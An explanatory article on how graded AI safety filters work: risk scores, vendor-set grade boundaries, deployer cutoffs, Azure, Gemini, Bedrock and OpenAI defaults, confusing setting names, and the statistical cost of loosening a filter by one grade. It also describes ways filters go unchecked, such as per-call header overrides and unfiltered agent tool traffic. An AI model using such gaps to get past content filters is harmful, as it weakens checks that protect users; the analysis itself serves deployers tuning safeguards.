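# How risk grades and deployer-chosen cutoffs determine how strict AI safety filters are

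## What is a graded safety filter, and what makes one strict?

A graded safety filter is a classifier that sorts the text or images going into or coming out of an AI model into a few ordered risk grades, such as safe, low, medium and high. The company that supplies the filter is the vendor, and the company that builds a product with it is the deployer. The deployer can run the filter on the user's message, the model's reply, or both, and picks the cutoff, which is the lowest grade the filter blocks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer such filters alongside the AI models on their cloud services.

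The filter is software separate from the model. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, says the classifier has "one job: read a piece of content and decide whether it's safe". The classifier doesn't chat or carry out tasks.

How much a filter blocks depends only partly on how strict its setting is. It also depends on where the vendor drew the lines between grades and on what people send.

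### From score to grade to block

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, includes a sample program that is a good borderline case. The developer tells the model to be as mean as possible, then asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The reply is a list of insults, but they hurt nobody because they are aimed at the universe.

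The filter first computes a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of four kinds of harm. In the sample, the harassment score is 0.716, and the scores for hate speech, dangerous content and sexual content are almost zero. The filter then converts the harassment score into a grade, which Google labels medium. Finally, it compares the grade with the cutoff the developer chose. The developer in the sample chose to block harassment at "low and above", so the program gets back an empty reply. If the developer had chosen to block "only high", the reply would have gone through.

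Google controls the first two steps, since it trained the classifier that produces the score and decided where medium begins. The deployer controls the third. Google's description of the grades does not give the scores that separate them. But another of its sample replies scored 0.954 for dangerous content and was graded high, so the boundary between medium and high is probably somewhere between 0.72 and 0.95, if it is the same for every kind of harm.

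The same guide also shows that scores can differ a lot before the cutoff is applied. In a second sample, which sends the same request to an older Gemini model, the harassment score is about 0.0003 and the reply passes. Either that model wrote something milder or its version of the filter scores differently; Google ties each filter version to a model version.

*FlexGuard* (2026), which describes a research filter with scores from 0 to 100, puts the blocking step into a formula. Write r(x) for the risk score of a message x and t for the cutoff score. The filter blocks x when

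r(x) ≥ t

so a smaller t is stricter. *FlexGuard* suggests 20 for strict use, 40 for moderate use and 60 for loose use. Grades add a layer to this. Suppose the vendor has placed three boundaries, b₁ < b₂ < b₃, between safe and low, low and medium, and medium and high. Blocking at "medium and above" is then the same as blocking when r(x) ≥ b₂. A deployer with four grades is really choosing among three scores that the vendor picked, often without knowing what they are.

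The text classifier in Microsoft's filter rates severity from 0 to 7, and Microsoft can merge neighbouring levels into four grades: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. Microsoft's example of hate at level 2 is "I hate you." Its example at level 3 is a complaint that the members of some group are all aggressive, and at level 4 it is a remark that they are all ugly. The first two are graded low and the third medium. Many readers would see a bigger jump from the first message to the second than from the second to the third, but only the second jump changes the grade.

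Statisticians call a scale like this ordinal, meaning that its labels give an order but not the distances between them. High is worse than medium, and medium is worse than low, but nobody has stated how large either gap is or whether the two are equal. Microsoft defines its grades in words, as "mild", "moderate" and "severe" harmful material, which can be ranked but have no unit. Loosening a filter by one grade is therefore not a fixed amount of change. Moving the cutoff from low to medium might release a few messages and moving it from medium to high many, or the reverse, depending on how the scores of the actual messages are distributed.

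### Likely harm and grave harm

Vendors also use the same labels to grade different things. Probability grades express how likely content is to be harmful, while severity grades express how bad the harm would be. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes probability grades, where "high" means the classifier is confident that the content is, for example, hateful. Microsoft uses severity grades, which are meant to reflect the consequences of showing the content to someone.

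Text can have a high probability grade and a low severity grade, or the reverse. "I hate you! You are so stupid" is almost certainly an insult, so its probability grade for insults should be high, yet Microsoft gives it as an example of low severity. A question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed has a low probability of harm, because nearly everyone who asks it wants to avoid an accident, but in the rare case where someone doesn't, somebody may die.

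Google's *Safety settings* uses two sentences to show how probability differs from severity. "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe. The document covers access to the Gemini models outside Google's cloud interface, and the filter it describes blocks by probability alone. The cloud interface scores both probability and severity, and its filter uses both by default.

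Suppose two deployers each block only what their filter grades as high, but one filter uses probability grades and the other uses severity grades. Even if both filters grade correctly by their own definitions, the first would probably block the insult and allow the question about poisonous gas. The second would allow the insult and might block the question.

### Counting the errors

To judge how strict a filter is, we need to count what it does to harmful and harmless messages separately. The table below shows these counts for 1,000 messages to an imaginary chatbot. Seven percent of the messages are harmful, roughly the same share as in ToxicChat, which Artificial Analysis used in its comparison and which consists of real prompts to a public chatbot. The other counts are invented.

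| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Harmless messages | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| Total | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 70 in 1,000. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks, 56 of 70, or 80 percent. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that get past the filter, 14 of 70, or 20 percent, so recall and miss rate always add up to 100 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks, 93 of 930, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are harmful, 56 of 149, or about 38 percent.

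This filter catches four in five harmful messages and blocks only one in ten harmless ones. Most of what it blocks is still harmless because harmless messages are so much more common. If the base rate fell to 1 percent and nothing else changed, the filter would block 8 harmful messages and 99 harmless ones, and precision would drop to about 7 percent. A deployer who looks only at blocked messages could conclude that the filter had become much worse.

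Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has the learner type "What should I do if I cut myself?", a message that could be among the 93. With the default filter, the model should answer. When the learner raises every category to the highest blocking level, the filter may block the question as a possible reference to self-harm. Yet Microsoft's definitions place first-aid tips and accidental injuries in the safe grade, which the filter doesn't block at any setting. If the question is about first aid and the filter blocks it, the classifier has graded it too high. The deployer would not notice this error under a looser cutoff, because the message would still get through.

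The operating point is the recall and false-positive rate that a given cutoff produces. In the table, recall is 80 percent and the false-positive rate is 10 percent. Loosening the cutoff can lower either number but never raise it, because the filter then blocks a subset of what it blocked before. Tightening does the opposite. The deployer wants high recall with few false positives, but changing the cutoff only lets them choose among the pairs this filter can reach.

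Some filters can reach very few levels of strictness. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that reasons in text before giving a verdict, and found 99.8 percent of its scores pinned at zero or one, which left almost nothing in between for a cutoff to separate. With the false-positive rate held to 1 percent, the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall.

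How strict a filter appears also depends on whether its results are counted by message or by conversation. *RealHarm* (2025), which tested ten moderation systems on documented failures of AI products, counted an unsafe conversation as detected if any single message in it set off the filter. By the same rule, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless messages would interrupt about 18 percent of harmless twenty-message conversations, if the errors are independent.

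### Real strictness

A filter's strictness is its operating point on a product's actual traffic, whatever its setting is called. Two products can therefore use the same filter at the same setting and differ widely in strictness. If the filter at "medium and above" catches 95 percent of blatant threats and 45 percent of veiled ones, its recall is 90 percent in a product where nine in ten harmful messages are blatant (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45). Its recall falls to 50 percent in a product where nine in ten are veiled (0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 45).

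For the same reason, test-set results do not carry over directly to live products. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) ran Microsoft's filter at "medium and above" on 1,250 conversations with prompts that trained annotators wrote by hand to cover all four severity grades. The set deliberately contains far more harm than ordinary traffic, and Hu and colleagues warn against using the block rate on it as an estimate for a live product.

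How strict a cutoff is also depends on the filter, because a risk score has no fixed meaning outside the filter that produced it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test built around Southeast Asian languages and cultures, notes that filters commonly use a cutoff of 0.5, but two well-known filters, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard, balanced precision and recall best near 0.1. Cutoffs can differ even within one family of filters. *PGuard* (2026) calibrates a separate cutoff for each version of its filter, and for one health-related category of replies, the cutoffs were 41, 65 and 99 percent for three versions running on the same underlying model.

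The name of a setting can mislead deployers about how strict it is. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* correctly describes blocking low, medium and high content as the "strictest filtering configuration". But in its overview of the newer version of the same service, Microsoft labels the "Low" threshold "least restrictive" and the "High" threshold "most restrictive", although by its own account "Low" flags everything from low upwards and "High" flags only the most severe content. At Amazon, "High" is the strictest setting because it refers to the strength of the filter, not the grade at which blocking starts. A deployer who moves from Microsoft's service to Amazon's and keeps the setting on "High" therefore goes from the loosest active filter to the strictest.

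### The model's own refusals

A product with a loose filter can still be safe, because developers also train models to decline harmful requests. The filter plays no part in these refusals, and Google notes that its filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior". In a Microsoft training exercise, the learner asks for an offensive joke about Scotsmen. The default filter may let the request through, but the model may then "self-censor" because of its training.

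This second layer can provide much of the protection. When Hu and colleagues compared filtering the prompt, the reply and both, filtering only the reply gave users the most useful answers. This was partly because the model already handled most harmful prompts safely, so a prompt filter would have blocked many exchanges that would have ended harmlessly. Filtering both let fewer harmful replies reach users but also blocked more conversations.

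A model's refusals make up for a loose filter less well when the two layers fail on the same messages. Of the 14 harmful messages that the filter in the table missed, the model might refuse 12. But if the filter missed them because their intent was well disguised, the model may miss it too. The layers can also interfere with each other. OpenAI warns developers who use its moderation classifier that it can flag a refusal that discusses the harmful subject.

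It is therefore hard to tell what effect a change of setting has had. A deployer on Microsoft's service who moves the cutoff from medium to high will see fewer blocks. For each message, Microsoft can return the category, the grade and whether the filter acted, but none of these shows whether the messages now getting through are harmful. The vendor knows where its boundaries lie but has no correct labels for this deployer's traffic. Users see only the replies they get. Published test results may not settle the question either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates the classifier by a measure that summarises precision and recall over all possible cutoffs, with values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It gives no recall or false-positive rate for the cutoff that raises the flag.

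## What can deployers set, and what are the defaults?

Default filtering differs by vendor. For the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft by default blocks content graded medium or high, in both prompts and replies. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. Amazon makes the deployer choose one filter strength for prompts and another for replies. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, a technical reference for its Bedrock service, lists both as required. OpenAI's moderation classifier returns scores and a yes-or-no flag but blocks nothing by itself, so the developer must write code to act on them.

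The table compares the four services according to the newest versions of their documentation.

| | Microsoft Azure | Google Gemini | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter grades | Severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Probability of harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (attempts to get round the filters); Google Cloud also grades severity | Confidence that content is hateful, insulting, sexual, violent, misconduct or an attack on the model | Confidence in each of 13 categories |
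| Grades | Safe, low, medium, high | Negligible, low, medium, high | None, low, medium, high | No grades: a score from 0 to 1 and a flag |
| Possible cutoffs | Low, medium, high | Low, medium, high, off | Low, medium, high, off | Any score the developer picks |
| Default | Medium and above | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | No default: the deployer must choose | Scores only, no blocking |
| Needs approval | Turning a filter off, or running it without blocking | On Google Cloud, getting scores without blocking | None listed | A separate classifier for child sexual abuse images |
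| Always blocked | High-severity content, unless the customer has approval | Content that endangers children; on Google Cloud also personal data | None listed | Nothing, though OpenAI runs separate checks on its models |

The same cutoff can block more on Google Cloud than in the Gemini API, the simpler route for developers, because Google Cloud's filter uses severity as well as probability. By default, it blocks a reply to a developer's program if either grade reaches the cutoff. Google Cloud's web console, where a deployer can set the cutoff by hand, uses only probability. For example, one of Google's sample replies is graded negligible for probability of hate speech but low, which is a higher grade, for severity. With the hate speech cutoff set at low, Google Cloud would block that reply to a program, but the console's filter would not block it as hate speech.

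When a deployer turns off blocking, the filter may stop running, or it may keep running and only report its grades. Reporting without blocking is much more useful to a deployer who wants to know what a looser setting would let through, but it can be harder to get. On Google Cloud, anyone can choose "Off", which returns no grades. "Block none" lets everything through and still returns the grades, but Google restricts it to some users. Microsoft requires approval for either option, though any customer can see the grades of content that falls below their cutoff. In Bedrock, reporting without blocking is an ordinary setting. Deployers can also disable the evaluation entirely, and AWS then doesn't charge for it.

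OpenAI lets deployers set the cutoff anywhere, but when a reply streams word by word, the scores arrive only after the model has finished writing. A product that displays the text as it streams has already shown the whole reply by then, so even the strictest cutoff can only remove it.

OpenAI runs its own checks in addition to any the deployer builds. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, introduced with GPT-5, that look for hazardous information and halt it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that automated safeguards can delay or withhold replies on those subjects, including replies to developers' programs. When OpenAI is highly confident that a deployer's user has broken OpenAI's policy, it can block that user's identifier from its models. OpenAI says it cannot currently reverse such a block.

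### Why "High" is strict in Bedrock and loose in Azure

"High" has opposite meanings in Azure and Bedrock because Microsoft names the setting after the mildest grade that the filter blocks, while Amazon names it after the filter's strength.

Microsoft's portal adds a third set of names. In Microsoft's training exercise, learners raise the threshold to "Highest blocking", and *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, a guidance page on a personal website, lists the other two levels as "Medium blocking" and "Lowest blocking". Like Amazon's names, these describe how much the filter blocks, so a higher blocking level corresponds to a lower severity threshold in Microsoft's documentation.

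| What the filter blocks | Azure threshold | Azure portal | Gemini | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | Low | Highest blocking | Block most | High |
| Medium and high | Medium | Medium blocking | Block some | Medium |
| High only | High | Lowest blocking | Block few | Low |

The middle row is the same under every scheme, so a deployer who has mixed up which direction is stricter won't notice while the setting stays at medium. When they first try to tighten the filter, they will loosen it instead.

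Microsoft's setup guide can lead deployers to adjust Azure's filters in the wrong direction. It tells them to start restrictive and relax later, but explains that this means beginning with "higher severity thresholds" and adjusting downward. In Azure, a higher severity threshold blocks less, so a deployer who follows this explanation literally starts with the loosest filter and tightens it with every adjustment. The guide also suggests testing a filter before using it in a live product, and a test with a few messages of known severity would quickly reveal the error.

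Google's names are the hardest to misread because "Block most" and "Block few" describe the result. Developers can set the built-in moderation in OpenAI's image models to "auto", the default, or "low", which filters less. So "low" is the strictest threshold in Azure, the weakest active filter in Bedrock, and the looser of two settings in OpenAI's image models.

### What does Microsoft's approval rule protect?

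Any Azure customer can set the cutoff to low, medium or high for each of the four harm categories, with separate choices for prompts and replies. Customers need Microsoft's approval only to turn a filter off or have it report content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" may apply for that approval, and according to Microsoft's guide in December 2025, it was not possible to become one, so the loosest setting then available to a new customer was to block only high-severity content.

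Customers therefore need approval only to let through content in the high grade, which covers such things as terrorist recruitment, suicide methods and the sexual abuse of children. Microsoft's definitions leave some very bad content in the medium grade. Microsoft grades instructions for a violent act against a person as medium, and its example is advice to kill a stranger in another city because the killer would be hard to trace. Its example of medium self-harm content is a message telling someone to kill themselves. A customer who moves the cutoff to high lets both through the filter without needing approval.

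There is a reasonable case for putting the line there. Some deployers have harmless reasons to let medium content through (the personal website above recommends "Lowest blocking" to insurers, whose files are full of medical and legal language), and reviewing every such request would be slow. The rule also stops a careless developer from removing the filter altogether. But any customer can raise the cutoff from medium to high, and for that step Microsoft relies on its code of conduct and the customer's judgment. I expect the rule's practical effect to depend mostly on where Microsoft draws the boundary between medium and high, which customers cannot change.

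The rule also covers fewer places than its wording suggests. For AI agents, which act through software tools, the four harm filters are compulsory only on what the user sends and what the user finally receives. Microsoft can also scan the messages between the model and its tools, but this feature is still in preview. In an example from Microsoft, an agent has a violence filter only at the two compulsory points, so text going to and from the tools isn't checked for violence. The agent's filter settings also replace those of the underlying model, so a strict setting on the model doesn't guarantee strict filtering in an agent built on it.

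A developer can also change the filter for a single call. A request to an Azure model can include a header, a line of technical information sent with the message, that names another of the customer's saved filter configurations to use instead of the deployment's own. The header doesn't work for requests that include images, which get the default filter, and a name that matches no saved configuration produces an error. The header probably doesn't let customers avoid the approval rule, since they would first have to create a configuration with the filter off. But the deployment's setting isn't a reliable guide to how strict a product is, because individual calls may have used a looser one. Organisations can also set minimum controls for all their deployments.

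In Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for office workers, users can use a toggle to turn off harmful-content protection within a conversation, for example to summarise offensive material, if an administrator has enabled the option. Azure developers need Microsoft's approval to turn off this kind of protection, although the two products may not use the same filter.

### How Google's default went from "Block some" to "Off"

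Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* gave the default cutoff for text as medium in February 2025, and it is still medium. For some image models that customers rent from its wider catalogue, Microsoft sets the default at low, which is stricter.

Google loosened the Gemini API's default filter settings over about two years. In July 2024, Google's guide to the API listed "Block some" as the default for every category, which blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm. By November 2025, Google had changed the default to "Block none" for newer stable models and kept "Block some" for the rest. By October 2026, the default was "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

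Only the first change affected users, because the second replaced "Block none" with "Off", and neither setting blocks anything. But if the two settings differ in the Gemini API as they do on Google Cloud, deployers on the newer default no longer receive the scores that would show what the filter might have caught.

Google attributes the current default to "the model's inherent safety", meaning it expects the model to refuse harmful requests on its own. Hu and colleagues found that the model they tested already handled most harmful prompts safely, which gives this expectation some support. But Google's guide has no figures for Gemini with the filters on and off, so a deployer cannot tell from it how much protection the old default added.

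In 2024 Google told developers that the default settings suited most uses and that they should adjust them only if their application consistently required it. Google's 2026 guide gives almost the same advice, but the default has changed from "Block some" to "Off". Advice that used to discourage developers from loosening the filter now discourages them from turning it on.

The list of adjustable categories also changed. The 2024 guide listed four, and the 2025 guide added civic integrity, which covers questions about elections. Most models in AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out Gemini, had that category set to "Block most", the strictest level. By October 2026, civic integrity had been removed from the list and jailbreaks had been added.

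Developers who relied on the documentation during these changes could easily have got the default wrong. The November 2025 guide said in one paragraph that the filters block medium and higher by default, and further down that newer stable models block nothing. In July 2026, Google's guide for cloud customers still gave two defaults. Its list of thresholds gave "Off" for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but its instructions for sending requests directly over the web gave medium and above, even though their sample command uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. The medium default is probably left over from an earlier version, since the console section of the guide and the newer Gemini API guide both give "Off". A developer who trusted the medium default and set no threshold would have wrongly believed that a filter was running.

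### Do the sliders in AI Studio still work?

AI Studio shows the adjustable filters as a row of sliders. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Why expose safety controls in AI Studio if they don't actually work?*, a user complained that they still got the message "Content blocked" after setting every category to "Off". Someone replied that the sliders are "a very old set of safety filters", kept as a fallback for early versions of Gemini, and that they no longer apply in most cases.

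Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager whom forum users repeatedly tagged in complaints about AI Studio, probably wrote the reply. It uses the phrase "we show in the UI" about the filter, which suggests a staff member wrote it, and a user in a second thread, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, quotes it as "Logan's response". That attribution comes from another user, so the reply can't be treated as a signed statement from Google.

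The reply also matches only part of Google's documentation. They agree on the "Off" default and the sliders' location under advanced settings. But the October 2026 guide still describes the filters as working, and the jailbreak category is newer than the 2025 guide. The thread therefore doesn't establish that turning the filters on has no effect.

A more likely explanation for the complaint is that something other than the sliders blocked the text. Google has protections that no deployer can adjust, and its newest guide lists separate error codes for the adjustable filter and for prohibited content. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) met a similar block while preparing *Dual Standards*, a study of AI moderation. They had planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge other models' replies, but the API refused every attempt on safety grounds. Google's documented default for newer stable models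 around that time was "Block none".

It is unclear why harmless fiction would trigger a fixed protection, since the ones Google describes mainly concern child safety and, on Google Cloud, personal data. Either these filters wrongly block some creative writing, or Google runs other checks that its guides to the sliders don't mention. The users' complaints don't show which is true, because few of them include the blocked text.

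### Are the web versions stricter than the API?

Only developers can change the settings discussed so far. People who use Gemini or ChatGPT in a browser get the settings the company has chosen, and Lipphardt and colleagues tested whether that makes the replies more restricted. They wrote 100 statements on sensitive subjects, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics. In one week of October 2025, they sent each statement to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the website, and collected 400 replies. They used the same introductory instruction throughout and did not change the API's safety settings.

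Judges then compared the two replies to each statement and decided which was more moderated. Two of the paper's authors did this together, and two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, did it separately. The table shows for how many of the 100 statements each judge found one version more moderated. In the remaining cases the judge saw no difference.

| Judge | Gemini: web more | Gemini: API more | ChatGPT: web more | ChatGPT: API more |
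|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web versions are consistently more restrictive. All three rows show a difference in that direction, but the human judgments provide very little support for the claim. For Gemini, the difference is only two statements. If coin tosses had decided the ten cases in which the annotators saw a difference, a split of six to four or wider would occur about 75% of the time.

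The AI judges found larger gaps, and Claude's are far too large to be due to chance. But the judges disagreed about what counts as moderation. On ChatGPT's replies, Claude and the human annotators agreed on only 14 percent of statements. Many of the sharpest disagreements were over replies that answered the question but added a warning, which one judge might count as moderation and another as ordinary care.

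A fourth measure gave mixed results. The researchers ran every reply through a classifier trained to recognise moderated text, and it labelled 82 percent of web replies as moderated, against 58 percent of API replies. ChatGPT followed this pattern, with 86 percent on the web and 26 percent through the API. Gemini was less restricted on the web by this measure, with 78 percent of replies labelled as moderated there and 89 percent through the API.

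Even if the gap is real, a filter may not be the cause. Gemini's API replies were about a third longer than its web replies, while ChatGPT's web replies were about twice as long as its API replies, so the companies probably give the two versions different instructions or settings. The study had no harmless statements for comparison and did not vary the safety settings, so we can't determine from it what the adjustable filters contributed.

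### How many deployers change the setting?

The vendors' guides explain how to loosen or disable a filter but not how many customers do so. Individual cases of developers using the loosest settings are easy to find, but they don't show how common this is. For example, pyVideoTrans, a video translation tool, tells its users that its code sets Gemini's filters to "Block None" and warns that Gemini may still refuse some material.

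How much a vendor's default matters depends on what share of deployers keep it. If most never open the settings, Google's move away from "Block some" removed a layer of filtering from most products built on its newer models, and Microsoft's medium cutoff is in effect the cutoff for most of Azure. If most deployers choose for themselves, the strictness of these products depends on thousands of separate decisions that only the vendors can count.

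## How much protection does one step of loosening cost?

Vendors mostly describe the effect of a setting in words. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, a guide to a Google filter for AI applications, rates the false-positive risk of its loosest active setting as "very low". The security firm Lakera tells customers to expect "some false positives" at the second of its four levels. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its filter says that no single accuracy estimate applies to every use. A deployer who loosens the cutoff by one grade therefore has to measure how much protection is lost. A simple statistical model shows what that loss depends on.

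### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The scores of harmful requests follow a bell curve of the same width with an average of 2. The curves overlap, so some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, and no cutoff can separate the two groups perfectly. The vendor sets the grade boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. These figures are illustrative.

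If t is the cutoff score and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − 2)

For "medium and above", t is 1.5. The false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(1.5), or 6.7 percent, and recall is 1 − Φ(−0.5), or 69.1 percent. The table shows the same calculation for all three settings, applied to one million requests, of which 10,000 (1 percent) are harmful.

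| Filter blocks | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and above | 93.3% | 30.9% | 668 | 305,452 | 3% |
| Medium and above | 69.1% | 6.7% | 3,085 | 66,139 | 9% |
| High only | 30.9% | 0.6% | 6,915 | 6,148 | 33% |

Moving the cutoff from "medium and above" to "high only" allows about 60,000 more harmless requests and 3,830 more harmful ones, more than doubling the number of harmful requests that get past the filter. That is about 16 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, which may be a good trade if the harmful requests are insults and a terrible one if they are attempts to build a weapon.

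### Why loosening looks like an improvement

Suppose the deployer's dashboard lists only blocked requests. Before the change, it shows about 73,000, of which 91 percent are harmless. Afterwards, it shows about 9,200, of which 67 percent are harmless. Complaints about wrongly blocked requests should also fall by about nine tenths. The dashboard doesn't show the 3,830 extra harmful requests that the filter now lets through, and the people who sent them have no reason to complain.

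The rise in precision is almost no evidence that loosening the filter was wise. Precision rises whenever the grade the filter stops blocking contains a smaller share of harmful requests than the grades it still blocks, which is true at every step if the grades are in the right order. A deployer who judged settings by precision alone would therefore always choose the loosest one that still blocks something.

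Even at the loosest setting, most blocks can be mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Google Cloud's guide says that Model Armor's "High" setting flags only content "with near-certainty of a violation", but two out of three blocks the imaginary filter makes at its loosest setting are mistakes.

Microsoft suggests that deployers who confirm that the filter wrongly blocked something, or missed something harmful, try customizing their severity settings. This is an imprecise way to fix a single mistake. If the imaginary filter wrongly grades a harmless request as medium, the deployer can let it through by moving the cutoff to high, but that also lets through every other request graded medium. About 64,000 of the million requests have that grade, and 6 percent of them are harmful.

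### Four grades, three settings

If the deployer could set the cutoff at any score, the possible pairs of recall and false-positive rate would form a continuous curve, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With four grades, the deployer can choose from only three points on that curve, one for each boundary between grades.

Suppose a deployer is willing to wrongly block 2 percent of harmless requests. If they could set the imaginary filter's cutoff freely, they would catch 48 percent of harmful requests. With grades, they must either wrongly block 6.7 percent of harmless requests or go down to 0.6 percent, where the filter catches only 31 percent of harmful ones.

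The steps between settings can also have very unequal effects. The boundaries of the imaginary filter are exactly one unit apart, but what the deployer gets for each extra harmful request changes a great deal:

| Step | Harmless requests freed | Extra harmful requests that pass | Freed per extra harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "low and above" to "medium and above" | 239,313 | 2,417 | 99 |
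| From "medium and above" to "high only" | 59,991 | 3,830 | 16 |
| From "high only" to off | 6,148 | 3,085 | 2 |

Each further step of loosening lets through more harmful requests for every harmless one, because requests with higher scores are more likely to be harmful. A deployer who was satisfied with the first step may therefore not be satisfied with the second.

The vendor can change how much recall a step loses without renaming anything. If the vendor of the imaginary filter moved the boundary between medium and high from 2.5 to 3, the step from "medium and above" to "high only" would lower recall by 53 percentage points instead of 38.

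### One step on a real filter

Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba's Qwen team that anyone can download, makes it possible to measure a step directly. It sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two modes: strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Switching from strict to loose is therefore the same as moving the cutoff up by one grade. (The controversial grade grew out of cases on which a stricter and a looser version of the filter disagreed.)

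In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested both modes of the 8-billion-parameter version on 3,195 requests, 1,479 of them harmful, and 4,338 replies from AI models, 1,040 of them harmful. The false-positive rates in the table are as published. The recall figures follow from the paper's counts and F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| | Recall | False-positive rate |
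|---|---|---|
| Requests, strict mode | 86% | 29.3% |
| Requests, loose mode | 50% | 5.9% |
| Replies, strict mode | 71% | 6.4% |
| Replies, loose mode | 50% | 1.7% |

Loosening the filter by one step lowered recall by 36 points on requests and 21 points on replies. On requests, it also removed four fifths of the false positives. A deployer who applies one mode to both gets a quite different tradeoff between recall and false positives on each.

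These results fit the two-curve model fairly well. The false-positive rate gives the distance from the cutoff to the centre of the harmless curve, and recall gives the distance from the cutoff to the centre of the harmful one, so together they give the distance between the curves. That distance is about 1.6 for requests in both modes and about 2.1 for replies, close to the 2 assumed for the imaginary filter. Two settings are too few to establish the shape of the curves, but the imaginary filter is not far better or worse than this real one. The false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the test deliberately includes harmless gray-area requests.

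Ovalle and colleagues also chose cutoffs by false-positive rate, and their results show how much the protection lost in one step of loosening varies between filters. With up to 10 percent of safe requests flagged, their own filter, Iris Content Guard, caught 88.6 percent of harmful requests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that they instructed to act as a filter, caught 87.3 percent. With the limit at 5 percent, Iris Content Guard still caught 78.6 percent, but DeepSeek caught only 46.6 percent. Ovalle and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's drop to the clustering of its scores near 0 and 1, a problem it shares with the reasoning filter mentioned earlier. Iris Content Guard had an advantage because it was trained on the safety policy that the test applies, but that doesn't explain why DeepSeek's catch rate fell so sharply.

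### Why the better mode depends on the test set

The Qwen team measured the two modes by F1, which is calculated as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 100 percent and is high only if both precision and recall are high. A filter with 90 percent recall and 10 percent precision has an F1 of 18 percent, although their ordinary average is 50 percent.

On English prompts, switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose raised its F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot prompts mentioned earlier. But the same switch lowered its F1 from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, another set of prompts with safety labels.

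The Qwen team attributes this to how the test sets were labelled. Strict mode blocks borderline prompts that loose mode lets through, which helps its score if annotators labelled most of them harmful but adds false positives if they labelled them harmless. According to the Qwen team, Aegis follows a stricter labelling policy, while a test set from OpenAI, on which loosening raised F1 from 68.8 to 81.3, follows a more permissive one. Both policies have a rationale. In some test sets, a borderline prompt is acceptable because the model may still answer it safely, while in others the goal is to stop it before it reaches the model.

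The share of harmful prompts in a test also affects which setting has the higher F1. The imaginary filter shows how strong this effect can be:

| Filter blocks | F1 if half of requests are harmful | F1 if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Low and above | 83% | 6% |
| Medium and above | 79% | 17% |
| High only | 47% | 32% |

Here the labels, the filter and the cutoffs are the same in both columns, but the ranking still reverses. When harmful requests are rare, even a modest false-positive rate produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones, so the loosest setting gets the highest F1. Only about 7 percent of ToxicChat is harmful, which probably explains some of loose mode's advantage there. In the versions that Ovalle and colleagues used, 31 percent of OpenAI's test set and 54 percent of Aegis 2.0, a newer relative of Aegis, were labelled harmful. The effect of these differing shares is hard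 to separate from that of the labelling policy, since annotators with a stricter policy will also label more prompts as harmful.

This matters to deployers who use F1 to choose a cutoff. If labelled examples are available, *FlexGuard* by default picks the cutoff with the highest F1 on them. Its test set, FlexBench, distinguishes strict, moderate and loose policies, which helps with the labelling problem. If the sample were half harmful, this method would choose "low and above" from the imaginary filter's three settings, and the product would block nearly a third of its harmless requests.

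*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues that recall at a fixed false-positive rate matters more than F1, because filters in live products have to keep false positives low. In its tests, at a 1 percent false-positive rate, a small classifier caught 44.8 percent of harmful content and a reasoning filter caught 10.1 percent. Recall at a fixed rate also doesn't depend on the share of harmful items in the test, although it still depends on how those items are labeled.

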